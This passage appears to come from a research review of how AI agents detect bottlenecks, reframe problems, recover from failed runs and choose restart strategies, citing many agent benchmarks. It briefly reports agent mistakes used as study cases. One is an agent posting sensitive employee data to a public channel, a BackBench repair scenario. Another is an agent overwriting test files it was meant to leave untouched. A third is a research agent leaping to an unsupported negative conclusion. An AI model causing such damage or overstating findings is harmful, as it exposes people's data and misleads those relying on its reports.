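So far, the agent has chosen between approaches it already has. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, considers when a solver should search for a new representation instead. The account is *resource-rational*, meaning that it takes the solver's limited time and memory as given and works out how best to use them. It starts from the return on each step of computation:

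ηₜ = ΔVₜ / cₜ

Here ΔVₜ is the progress made in step t and cₜ is the step's cost. If a coding agent fixes eight failing tests in 16 steps, its return is half a test per step. If the ninth test takes ten steps and the next 20 steps fix nothing, the return falls to 0.1 and then to zero. Aenugu calls a sustained fall like this a *bottleneck*.

A bottleneck alone is not a reason to switch, because finding a new representation also costs something. The switch is worthwhile when

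E[C_discover(r) + C*(X; R ∪ {r})] < E[C_solve | X, R]

where X is the problem, R is the solver's current stock of concepts and methods, and r is a new one. The left side is the expected cost of finding r and then solving the problem with its help. The right side is the expected cost of carrying on without it. Suppose the calendar agent expects to need 25 more edits to the formatting file. If it could read everything else that affects meeting times in five steps and make the repair in three, the comparison would be 8 against 25, and it should look elsewhere.

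Progress monitoring theory also holds that people look for different moves when progress is too slow. Aenugu also considers how much effort the alternative would take, which can explain why someone might change a representation that still works. Long multiplication gave John Napier correct answers, but he found it so tedious that he invented logarithms, which replace multiplication with addition. Logarithms saved other people work for centuries, a benefit that a test with only one problem would miss.

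The inequality is hard to use. If the current representation contains no solution, as when someone tries to cover the cut chessboard with dominoes, finding one would take infinite effort. Any chance of this makes the right side infinite, so the inequality would favour switching from the first step. To avoid this, the solver needs a limit on what a solution is worth, which the stopping rule supplies. The solver also has to estimate the effort of finding an idea it has not had yet, and Aenugu leaves open how new ideas arise.

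The evidence comes from famous mathematical breakthroughs, which fit the pattern partly because they succeeded. A list of breakthroughs leaves out mathematicians who dropped a good approach too early. Someone searching a desk for a letter also makes no progress until they find it, but they are right to open the next drawer.

### Measuring productive effort

A measure of productive effort should be able to recognise a search that looks idle until it succeeds. Suppose an agent has finished a mathematical proof except for one missing lemma (an intermediate result). It has a list of 80 equally likely candidates, exactly one of which will work, and a proof checker that answers every failure with the same message. It tries them in order and succeeds on the 61st. A second agent with the same list keeps rewording the first ten, none of which works. Here is how the two compare after 60 attempts:

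| Measure | Agent that works through the list | Agent that rewords ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Different replies from the checker | 1 | 1 |
| Information gained about the right lemma | 2.0 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Distinct candidates tested | 60 | 10 |
| Parts of the proof completed | All but one | All but one |
| Succeeds if allowed 100 attempts | Yes | No |

**New information per step.** A simple version of this measure counts the steps that are not loops. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as an earlier action repeated with the same result. Under exact matching, neither agent counts as looping, because the second changes its wording. It works better to measure information in bits. Identifying the right one of 80 candidates takes log₂ 80 = 6.3 bits, and after 60 failures the remaining 20 candidates leave 4.3 bits to gain. The first agent averages 0.03 bits per failed attempt, then gains 4.3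 bits when it finds the right candidate. The second gains nothing after its tenth attempt. An alarm set for tasks that yield information faster would stop both agents.

A high score can also mislead. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, an agent planning a birthday weekend in New York spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May and looking through baseball fixtures. It kept finding new information but used all 200 steps without writing the plan.

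Experimenters also have to decide whether information counts as new when the agent has seen it before but no longer has access to it. In *DeLoop*, the share of tasks in which a small model looped rose from 29.0% to 57.3% when the harness replaced the model's full history with summaries. An agent that can no longer see an earlier result may have good reason to fetch it again. Duan and colleagues found that summaries slightly reduced looping in their terminal agents, so the effect probably depends on what the summary keeps.

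**Counting the distinct hypotheses tested** separates the two agents most clearly, provided that someone recognises the reworded candidates as the same. An experimenter who plants a fault can list its possible causes beforehand and count how many the agent's checks have ruled out. For the calendar program, a dozen edits to the formatting file would count as testing one hypothesis. However, the count ignores plausibility, so 60 absurd lemmas would score as well as 60 plausible ones. It also undervalues depth, because an agent that spends 60 steps on one difficult calculation gets credit for only one hypothesis, even if it is the right one.

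**Progress against a reference.** The experimenter can compare the agent's work with a known solution or have a separate program verify it. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set tasks such as collecting 50 or 100 items from code repositories. A verifier counted only distinct, valid items, so an agent could not improve its score by submitting duplicates or announcing that it had finished. The two coding agents tested completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition. In the proof example, both agents remain one lemma short for 60 attempts, so this measure cannot distinguish them. A proof by another route would also earn no credit until it was complete.

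The most direct way to test whether an agent is making progress or looping is to let it continue. Results vary widely between agents and tasks. In *Odysseys*, doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 44.5% to 76.5%. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of desktop work, Kimi K2.6 had solved 34.3% of tasks by step 100 and 35.7% by step 181, and it solved no more after step 200, although it was allowed 300. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) switched off the token limit that had ended many runs, after which some agents did substantially better and others did not.

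*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides real cases of agents that seemed to be making no progress but later improved their results. The agents had 12 or 24 hours to speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs AI models, and were prompted to keep working if they tried to finish early. In 51 of 150 runs, an agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its allotted time without improvement. One agent's best score stayed at 6.05 for nearly seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

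Stopping every run after a flat quarter would therefore have lost an improvement in about a third of the runs, although in 22 of those 51 runs the new score was at most 1% higher than the previous one. Judging whether waiting was worthwhile also requires knowing how many equally long flat stretches never ended in a gain.

The size of the extension matters too. If the harness had stopped the proof search after 50 attempts, an extension of ten would have made the search look hopeless, even though the next attempt completed the proof. Experimenters can save the agent's state and continue from it several times to estimate the chance of success at that point and reduce the role of luck. But a low success rate may be due to the conversation the agent resumes rather than the task. *Stateless Language Agents* reports that resumed agents largely repeated their decision to stop, so experimenters need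 to compare them with agents that start afresh.

A success in one of these continuations also doesn't prove that the agent stopped too early. In the example with W = 20, if an agent that stopped after 14 failures had continued for up to ten more attempts, it would have succeeded 31% of the time. On average, continuing would have used 8.3 attempts and returned value equal to only 6.2 attempts.

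## Whether agents can reframe a problem

An agent that drops a failing approach at the right moment still needs a better one. It may already know of one, but if every approach it can think of rests on the same mistaken view of the problem, it has to change that view first. The evidence on whether agents can do this is mixed, partly because the change is hard to see in a log.

### What would count as reframing

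A new representation of a problem makes new moves available, so it should change what the agent does. Suppose the calendar agent has edited the formatting file ten times. If it writes "wait, let me reconsider" and then makes an eleventh edit, only its wording has changed. If it starts checking where the program gets its time zone, and later steps build on what it finds, it probably has a new idea of what the fault could be. The evidence for this is stronger if the agent could have made those checks all along but had ignored them.

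Announcing a new approach may have no effect on a model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each step of a model's written reasoning influenced its final answer. More than 30% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote for a set of maths problems had almost no influence. Removing the least influential half of the steps largely preserved models' performance.

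A model's representation of a problem can also change without its output mentioning the change. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the model QwQ-32B block-stacking puzzles in which unrelated words replaced the names of the moves, so that "pick up" might become "attack". It solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the renamed ones. As it reasoned, its internal encoding of each move became more alike across the different sets of names. Copying encodings from late in successful runs into the early stages of new ones raised accuracy to as much as 43%, so the change in representation helped the model solve the puzzles.

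Accuracy varied from 5% to 47% depending on the replacement words. It was lowest when the words formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting. This resembles Ohlsson's account of people, in which familiar knowledge hinders problem solving. But gradually learning what a word means in a puzzle is a much smaller feat than dropping an assumption after an impasse.

### Changes of strategy in written reasoning

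d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for "Aha!" moments in over a million pieces of written reasoning. They trained small models on cryptic crosswords, maths problems and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle much like Jones's car-park game, and tested them repeatedly during training. Most of the results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a tiny model by 2026 standards.

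To find changes of strategy, the researchers first searched the tested model's output for cues such as "wait" and "actually". GPT-4o then judged whether the tested model had abandoned one strategy for another, and doubtful cases counted as no change. On maths problems, GPT-4o's judgements agreed well with the majority view of human readers (κ = 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The method misses any change that the tested model does not put into words.

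Across all the models trained, 6.31% of attempts contained a change of strategy. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 2.57% of attempts with a change and 16.44% of attempts without one. Most of that gap comes from combining three very different kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Attempts with a change | Correct with a change | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
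| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the attempts with a change were at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without one. On maths, a gap of about eight percentage points remained after d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem. Crosswords are the most relevant case because the solver has to read the clue in a new way. The model was right twice as often on crosswords after a change, but that difference was not significant after controlling for the clue. Another analysis in the paper, with the same number of crossword attempts, found accuracy six points lower after a change.

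The maths result does not show that changing strategy did harm, because a model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro regard the changes as symptoms of unstable reasoning. They used the term "Aha!" only when earlier versions of the model had failed the problem and rarely changed strategy on it, and attempts with a change now did better than the average. Only 1.79% of samples met these conditions.

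They also ran the model again after its first answer, with an added message telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on maths, by less than half a percentage point on crosswords, and hardly at all on Rush Hour. On maths, the second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

These figures cover all answers, whether or not the model was uncertain. The gains were larger among the fifth of answers with the highest entropy, so uncertainty helps identify when a second attempt is worthwhile. This is only weak evidence of reframing, because a second attempt can also fix a calculation error, and the gain was small on the crosswords, where a new reading matters most.

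### Signs of fixation

An early test of the Einstellung effect in language models found little evidence of it. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models six sums with a shortcut and six without. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, for example, the sevens cancel. Haq and colleagues interpreted the extra steps models took when told to reason in writing as signs of a mental set. But a mental set should make solutions to the shortcut sums longer when models start with the sums without a shortcut, and this did not happen. With six sums per condition, one answer changes a score by about 17 percentage points.

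Later tests are more demanding. *MemTrapBench* (2026) is designed with 30–40 turns in which a complicated strategy works, followed by a similar-looking problem that suits a simple one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that nine models responded to how problems looked instead of what the problems required, although it tested the models without extended reasoning.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. Agents handled scheduling requests using three interchangeable groups of tools, only one of which was reliable at a time. The reliable group sometimes changed silently, while in matched control runs it stayed the same. After a change to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, compared with 98% in the control. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 39%, compared with 80%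 in the control.

GPT-5.5 mainly called several groups at once, which works without identifying the reliable group. A prompt to reuse whatever had last succeeded, and to switch after a failure, raised its score for concentrating on the reliable group from 0.14 to 0.86. The same prompt raised Gemini's score only from 0.25 to 0.32. The agents had every tool from the start, so this test measures switching between known options and does not require a new representation.

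Finding hidden rules comes closer to reframing a problem. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks such as working out how symbols on a grid affect their score. It attributes many failures to *in-context locking*, in which an agent holds on to early assumptions and explores only a narrow range of actions. As further evidence, it reports that GLM-4.5's median entropy fell over its runs, then rose near the end, probably because the model was writing its final answer.

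Falling entropy can also mean growing confidence in the right answer, but GLM-4.5's low scores make that less likely here. Extra steps did not reliably help GLM-4.5. On the grid task, its average score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. On a task about alien genetics, it did best with 25 steps, the smallest budget tested. Comparing entropy in successful and failed runs of the same task would better test whether falling entropy reflects progress or an impasse.

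*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also hid the rules. In one task, the agent had to turn on a set of lights, but a switch could affect several lights at once. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 44% of attempts, and people in 82%. When given the rules, the strongest models succeeded almost every time, so they could evidently use the rules but had trouble discovering them.

Xu and colleagues then read 47 of Gemini's failed runs. They found too little exploration in 38, memory problems in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in 2, with many runs showing more than one problem. A loop detector could catch the repeated invalid actions. The exploration failures are harder to interpret. The agent typically settled early on a poor strategy without systematically testing others. It may have been fixated, or it may have been considering the right kind of rule but tested too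 few examples.

### Narrowing ideas in AI research

Longer projects give an agent more chances to start again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions.

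The reviewers thought that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents had difficulty after small, quick experiments counted against those hypotheses. One reviewer, David Africa, observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." The other agent was asked to find a way to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours and did not fundamentally change direction in the roughly 110 hours it had left.

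Both agents regularly asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They could have started afresh by giving the question to a helper agent that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did.

The second agent did change one part of its representation, the goal. After failing to build a detector, it argued that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer called this inference from a few failures "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues required each agent to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion. Because a new representation can be worse than the old one, a test of reframing has to check whether the change helps.

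The paper's co-authors disagree about the cause. Their proposed explanations include a lack of creativity, short-sightedness and fixation. A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced many of the same failures. But two projects are a small sample, and the researchers could not test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited.

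### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and that mathematicians had been unable to solve since. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid gives about 2*n* such pairs, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair contains two points.

Choosing a longer distance as the unit gives more pairs. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8*n* pairs. Erdős used larger numbers of this kind, but he conjectured that the total could never grow much faster than *n*, with a limit of *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

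OpenAI (2026) reports that the model disproved this by proving that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* why the solution was hard to find. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + b*i*, where a and b are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. A natural generalisation is to choose one richer number system and take more and more points from it by raising the limit on the size of the numbers. Sawin shows that this only recovers Erdős's original result, whichever system one chooses, so it gives no hint that the choice matters. The model instead kept the size limit fixed and moved through a sequence of increasingly complex systems.

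### Reframing or broad search

The solution looks like constraint relaxation, but the model may not have reached it that way. In one line of reasoning that reads like reframing, the model suggests that the enormous complexity of some algebraic examples may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". However, Arul Shankar, another contributor to the remarks, describes the model going quickly through a vast range of ideas until it reached the crucial one, then working it out methodically.

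Different obstacles had held the mathematicians back. Tim Gowers writes that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture, so he would have had to drop an assumption. Jacob Tsimerman did look for a counterexample and even thought of using increasingly complex systems, but such constructions take a lot of time and often fail, so he mainly needed persistence. Most of the model's reasoning was a search for counterexamples, so it may never have made Gowers's assumption.

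Reframing and search can also be parts of the same process, because a solver can look for a new problem space, in Kaplan and Simon's terms, by trying many. The evidence best fits a broad search across representations, followed by persistence with a promising one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model as designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had no special software for searching proof strategies, so any such search took place in its own reasoning.

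Differences between the tasks may partly explain the contrast with the research agents. A proof can be checked step by step, whereas a badly designed experiment can appear to refute a good hypothesis. OpenAI also tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and one success does not show how often it remained stuck on the others.

A fuller record could help settle how the model found its solution. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, not the original. The original would show whether the crucial idea followed repeated failures with a fixed number system or was just the next on a long list of approaches to try. Records of the model's other attempts would show how often it had the same idea and dropped it.

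Even the complete text could mislead, since some written steps have little effect on the answer. OpenAI could test the crucial passage by restarting the model many times from just before it. If most restarts reached the same idea, the earlier work probably led to it, but if very few did, luck and the number of attempts probably mattered more. Inserting the idea at the start of other runs would show how much of the difficulty lay in finding it.

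### A proposed test

Planting obstacles in tasks would make it easier to distinguish reframing from both skill and search. The following design is a proposal, and its results are invented for illustration.

The experimenter builds pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the usual approach works. In one version of the calendar task, the fault is in the formatting file, and in the other it is in the settings file. Both versions have the same failing test and message, and each repair changes one line. Every run starts from the same history, in which three plausible edits to the formatting file have already failed. In separate runs, the experimenter tells the agent which file is faulty, to check that it can make both repairs equally well.

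The agent then receives one of three hints, each ten words long:

| Purpose | Hint |
|---|---|
| Relax one constraint | The cause may lie outside the file that formats times. |
| Prompt a general rethink | The cause may be different from what you first assumed. |
| Neutral control | The failing test may take several seconds to finish running. |

The general prompt is there because asking a model to reconsider can raise its accuracy without telling it anything about the problem. Suppose that 100 runs in each condition gave these success rates:

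| Hint | Fault in formatting file | Fault in settings file |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | 90% | 30% |
| General rethink | 88% | 45% |
| Relaxed constraint | 86% | 80% |

With the neutral hint, the agent's success rate is 60 points lower when the usual approach cannot work than when it can. The hint that relaxes the constraint raises success by 50 points when the usual approach cannot work and lowers it by 4 points when it can, so the effect specific to reframing is 50 − (−4) = 54 points. The margin of error is about 15 points if the runs are independent. This agent could make the repair but usually did not think to look in the right place, and a general prompt to reconsider helped only partly. If the relaxing hint had made no difference, the misleading assumption would probably not have been the main obstacle.

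*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) is a precedent for helping models only with how a problem is represented. It restates problems in other forms without revealing the answer, and gives eight models the same solving instructions throughout.

An agent that succeeds with the neutral hint may have reframed the problem or simply opened every file. Experimenters can tell which by adding irrelevant files. An agent that opens *N* files in random order will find the right one after opening (*N* + 1)/2 on average, which is 5 out of 9 files or 50 out of 99. If the number of files it opens grows in this way, it is searching. If it goes almost straight to the settings with both 9 and 99 files, it has probably reconsidered what could make a meeting appear late. The irrelevant files should also mention times and dates, or the agent could find the right file with a text search.

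To compare how much help different solvers need, Gowers suggests a rough measure of difficulty, 2^k + t, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time needed to solve the problem with them. The first term grows exponentially because a solver without the hints could try every possible hint of that length. For the unit distance problem, "look for a counterexample" might be only one bit long, but Gowers points out that it is worth more to someone who is confident that the conjecture is true. A test should therefore also record what the agent believed before it received the hint.

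## Measuring recovery after failed attempts

An agent that finds a better approach still has to carry it out among the leftovers of its earlier attempts. The calendar agent has to work around its abandoned edits, with an input (its *context*) full of work on the wrong fault. *Context pollution* is the harm that these leftovers do to later attempts, whether they are in the context or in the environment.

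Experimenters measure recovery mainly by starting an agent from the remains of a failed run, or by interrupting or damaging a run in progress. A success rate alone would mix recovery with general ability, so both designs need a baseline. The baseline is the same agent's score on the same tasks, from a clean start in the first design and without the disturbance in the second.

### Starting from a failed run

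In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that develops long-running agents, took the first approach. It had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It kept only the failed runs, then had five stronger models take over from what those runs had left behind. Because gpt-4o-mini produced the failed runs, none of the five had an advantage from leaving itself less to fix.

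The models averaged 26.3% from a clean start and 11.2% from the failed runs, a relative fall of 57%. Their ranking also changed: Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean score, 34.8%, but came third at recovery, while GPT-5 came first at recovery despite a clean score of only 20.2%. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability. This is plausible, but with five models, some of the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

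The size of the fall is harder to interpret because Letta doesn't say whether the 26.3% covers every task or only those that gpt-4o-mini failed, which are probably harder. If gpt-4o-mini solved 10% of the tasks and the stronger models solved all of those too, the stronger models' clean score on the remaining tasks would be (26.3 − 10)/90 = 18.1%, and the relative fall would be 38%.

Newer models are far better at such work. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, though its tasks differ from those in Letta's test. Newer models can still struggle to recover from a failed run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 runs that had failed the same check five times in a row, then let the agent continue from each endpoint with a prompt that pointed out the repeated failure and asked for a different approach. The agent, running on GPT-5.4,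 solved 8% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% of the whole benchmark from a clean start. The gap overstates the harm done by what the failed attempts left behind, because the 50 endpoints came only from tasks the agent had just failed.

### A damaged environment or a misleading history

Letta tried to separate the effect of the altered environment from the effect of the failed history by varying what the new agent received. Agents given only the altered environment scored well below those given a clean start. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered scores further, and adding the full list of actions gave the worst results. The first comparison measures the effect of damage to the environment, and the others measure the effect of the history on an agent already working in the damaged environment. Letta did not test the failed history in a clean environment.

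Other evidence suggests that a record of earlier work can help. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and had three models take over. Given only the files, the new agents solved 34.3% to 46.4% of the tasks, depending on the model. With a full record of the earlier work, they solved 49.2% to 52.5%, and the median number of recorded actions and results fell by more than half.

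The benefit extended to runs in which the first agent had already failed a test. At the 31 points just after it had failed and begun to respond, the most useful form of history let Qwen solve four more tasks and Devstral, another model, solve six more.

The two studies differ in what the new agent inherited. Letta kept only complete failures by a weak model. KC and Budathoki interrupted a more capable agent regardless of how it was doing, and the code was already correct at 61 of the 181 interruption points. KC and Budathoki also told the new agent to treat the record as evidence to check. An agent probably saves effort when it inherits mostly sound work but tends to repeat the earlier mistakes when it inherits a hopeless attempt.

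### Interrupting a run and damaging it

*ContinuityBench* is a framework for adding interruptions to existing benchmarks. An agent first completes a task without interruption. In a second run, the harness stops the agent at a chosen point, then resumes the task from the current state of the environment. The resumed agent receives a structured summary of the earlier work, a summary with the full history, or neither.

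On three benchmarks, with agents running on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, interruption reduced average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. Agents given only a summary did better than agents given the summary and the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is weak evidence that the extra history did harm, because if the two options were equally good, the summary alone would still win at least 11 times about a quarter of the time. The result does suggest that a longer record isn't reliably better.

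Comparing a disturbed run with an uninterrupted one shows how much the disturbance hurt performance, but not whether a particular recovery step helped. To test a recovery step, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, continued each run twice from the same point, once with the step and once without. Their agent did simulated household tasks. At one point, the harness showed it the result of an action from two steps earlier instead of the current result. The recovery step was to look at the surroundings again.

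In 106 tasks, an immediate look rescued 17 runs that would otherwise have failed and ruined 10 that would have succeeded, a net gain of seven runs, or 6.6 percentage points. When the agent had accurate information all along, the look rescued two runs and ruined six. Counting only successes after the look would credit it with runs that would have succeeded anyway.

In another set of tasks, the look rescued ten runs, but eight of those also succeeded when the harness hid what the agent would have seen, so most of the rescues did not need the new information. Any extra text in the context may have been enough to make the model change its failing approach.

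### Returning to a checkpoint

Zhuang and colleagues built AgentRewind, a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in its own run. At every step, the system saves the agent's context and workspace files. When the agent judges that it can make no further progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

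MettleBench is a set of 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered list of 5 to 12 checks. After each submission, the agent learns only about the first check it failed. The run ends if it fails the same check five times in a row. The agent solved 87.8% of the tasks when it could rewind and 62.2% when it could only continue. In a second comparison, the agent started from 50 endpoints of failed runs and recovered in 15 runs with rewinding and 4 without. This comparison isolates the effect of rewinding especially well because each pair of runs began with identical files and context.

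Zhuang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time:

| What the system does when the agent rewinds | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Restores files and context, adds a note | 87.8% |
| Restores files only, adds a note | 65.9% |
| Restores files and context, adds no note | 51.2% |
| Restores context only, adds a note | 43.9% |
| (No rewinding) | 62.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. Rewinding only the context leaves the agent with a record that no longer matches its files. An agent that isn't told why it was rewound is likely to repeat its mistake, especially because Zhuang and colleagues set the model to always choose the most probable text.

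MettleBench favours rewinding because many of its tasks involve steps that are hard to undo, such as rewriting a project's history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhuang and colleagues did not design, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also cannot undo anything outside the workspace, such as a request sent to another company's server.

Without saved checkpoints, an agent has to undo its mistakes through its own actions. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents that use a mouse and keyboard can do this. They stopped a successful run partway, pushed the agent off course and let it try to return. To judge whether it had, they compared the screens and replayed the rest of the original actions to see whether the task still succeeded. The replay can reveal damage that the screen doesn't show, such as a changed settings file.

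When left to carry on, the best open model, EvoCUA-32B, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Instructing agents to return to a specified state raised the models' success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, though much less for those trained extensively on completing desktop tasks. Adding this recovery step to whole tasks raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score only slightly, from 70.3% to 71.8%, and lowered EvoCUA-32B's from 54.9% to 51.6%. A failed attempt to undo a mistake can leave the agent in a worse state than either the original one or the one the mistake produced.

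### Repairing harm

Some mistakes have consequences that matter more than the unfinished task. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a benchmark that tests how agents clean up after such mistakes. In one case, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. A good repair includes deleting the message, checking who still has access, and telling the people affected. The benchmark has 25 starting situations, each with a 15-step and a 50-step version, for a total of 50 tasks.

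People chose the better of two complete repairs. The baseline was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues then had a model write ten repair plans for each task, and a small model trained on human preferences picked one for the agent to carry out. The fitted ratings imply that people would prefer the resulting repair to the baseline's 67% of the time. When a model chose the plan using written criteria instead, the figure was 61%.

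These scores are relative, so they don't show how often the agent repaired the harm. BackBench also has no clean-start condition, so an agent could do well because it is good at using a computer in general. People often disagree about what a good repair is. When two people judged the same pair of written plans, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.15). Experimenters could score some parts objectively, such as whether the message is gone, and leave only the trade-offs to human judgement.

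### When restarting beats continuing

Recovery is unnecessary if starting again takes fewer steps. Suppose half of an agent's runs on a task finish in 10 steps and half in 200, for a mean of 105. If the harness restarts every run that has not finished by step 10, each attempt takes 10 steps and has an even chance of success. The agent needs two attempts on average, so the mean falls to 20 steps.

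More generally, if *T* is the number of steps a run would take and the harness restarts it after *c* steps,

mean steps to finish = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c)

The numerator is the average length of an attempt, and the denominator is its chance of finishing. With *c* = 9, no attempt finishes. With *c* = 100, the mean is (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100)/0.5 = 110 steps, slightly worse than never restarting. According to *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017), a badly chosen restart time can be much worse than not restarting.

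In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman showed that restarting after a fixed cut-off is optimal when the distribution of run lengths is known. When it is unknown, they proposed attempts of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. According to *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), the expected time of this strategy exceeds the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor, and no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee.

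That guarantee can still leave an agent worse off than never restarting, as *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out. In the example, the sequence wastes 64 steps on attempts that are too short and takes about 137 steps on average. If the harness counts in units of ten steps, with attempts lasting 10, 10, 20 and so on, the average falls to about 22 steps. Even a rough idea of how long a good run takes is therefore very useful.

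Restarting helps only if the number of steps an agent needs varies by chance between runs of the same task. If half the tasks always take 10 steps and the other half always take 200, a harness that restarts after step 10 will never finish the longer tasks. The pooled run lengths would look the same if every task took 10 steps on half its runs and 200 on the rest, so developers need several runs of each task to tell these cases apart.

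Whether a run should continue or start again also depends on how much work remains. In the first example, a run at step 185 needs only 15 more steps, so continuing is better. Real runs also build up finished work. In one MettleBench task, the agent had to repair a library for astronomy files and make a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It repaired the library, but then a wrong setting overwrote the six files.

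An agent that continued could not recreate the lost files exactly and passed 9 of 10 checks. Restarting brought the files back but discarded the repairs, and none of 26 restarts passed every check, even though the agent kept notes from earlier attempts. The agent that rewound to just before the catalogue step kept the repairs, recovered the files and passed all 10 checks.

Restarts can also do worse on average. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, restarting with notes solved 70.8% of tasks, while continuing solved 78.7%. Bang and colleagues found that returning EvoCUA-32B to an intermediate point solved more tasks than a full reset with the same number of retries, though the advantage shrank as retries increased. A restart discards useful progress when the run has completed work that passes its checks or ruled out causes that a fresh agent would have to test again. Notes can preserve the ruled-out causes,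 but the agent still has to redo the completed work.

### Retrying with a failed attempt in view

Often a harness simply tells the agent to try again, with the failed attempt still in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this as a task of *T* steps, each of which fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and a higher probability ε₁ on later ones. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and each later one with probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The chance of success within *K* attempts is then

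P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applies this model to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6% within three. The model matches the observed 81.2% when p₁, the chance that an attempt succeeds after a failed one, is set to 11.3%. If a task has eight steps, this implies that each step fails about seven times as often after a failed attempt as it does on the first attempt.

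The match is weak evidence of contamination, because Yang chose the value of one free parameter to reproduce one result. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the source of the figures, describes three consecutive attempts but does not say that failed ones stayed in the context. Differences in difficulty between issues could explain the result equally well. If the agent always solved 69.3% of the issues, never solved 17.1% and had an even chance on the other 13.6%, independent attempts would also give 76.1% and 81.2%. In Yang's data, an agent that started afresh each time solved only 49.5% of issues within five attempts, although the independence formula predicts 86.7%.

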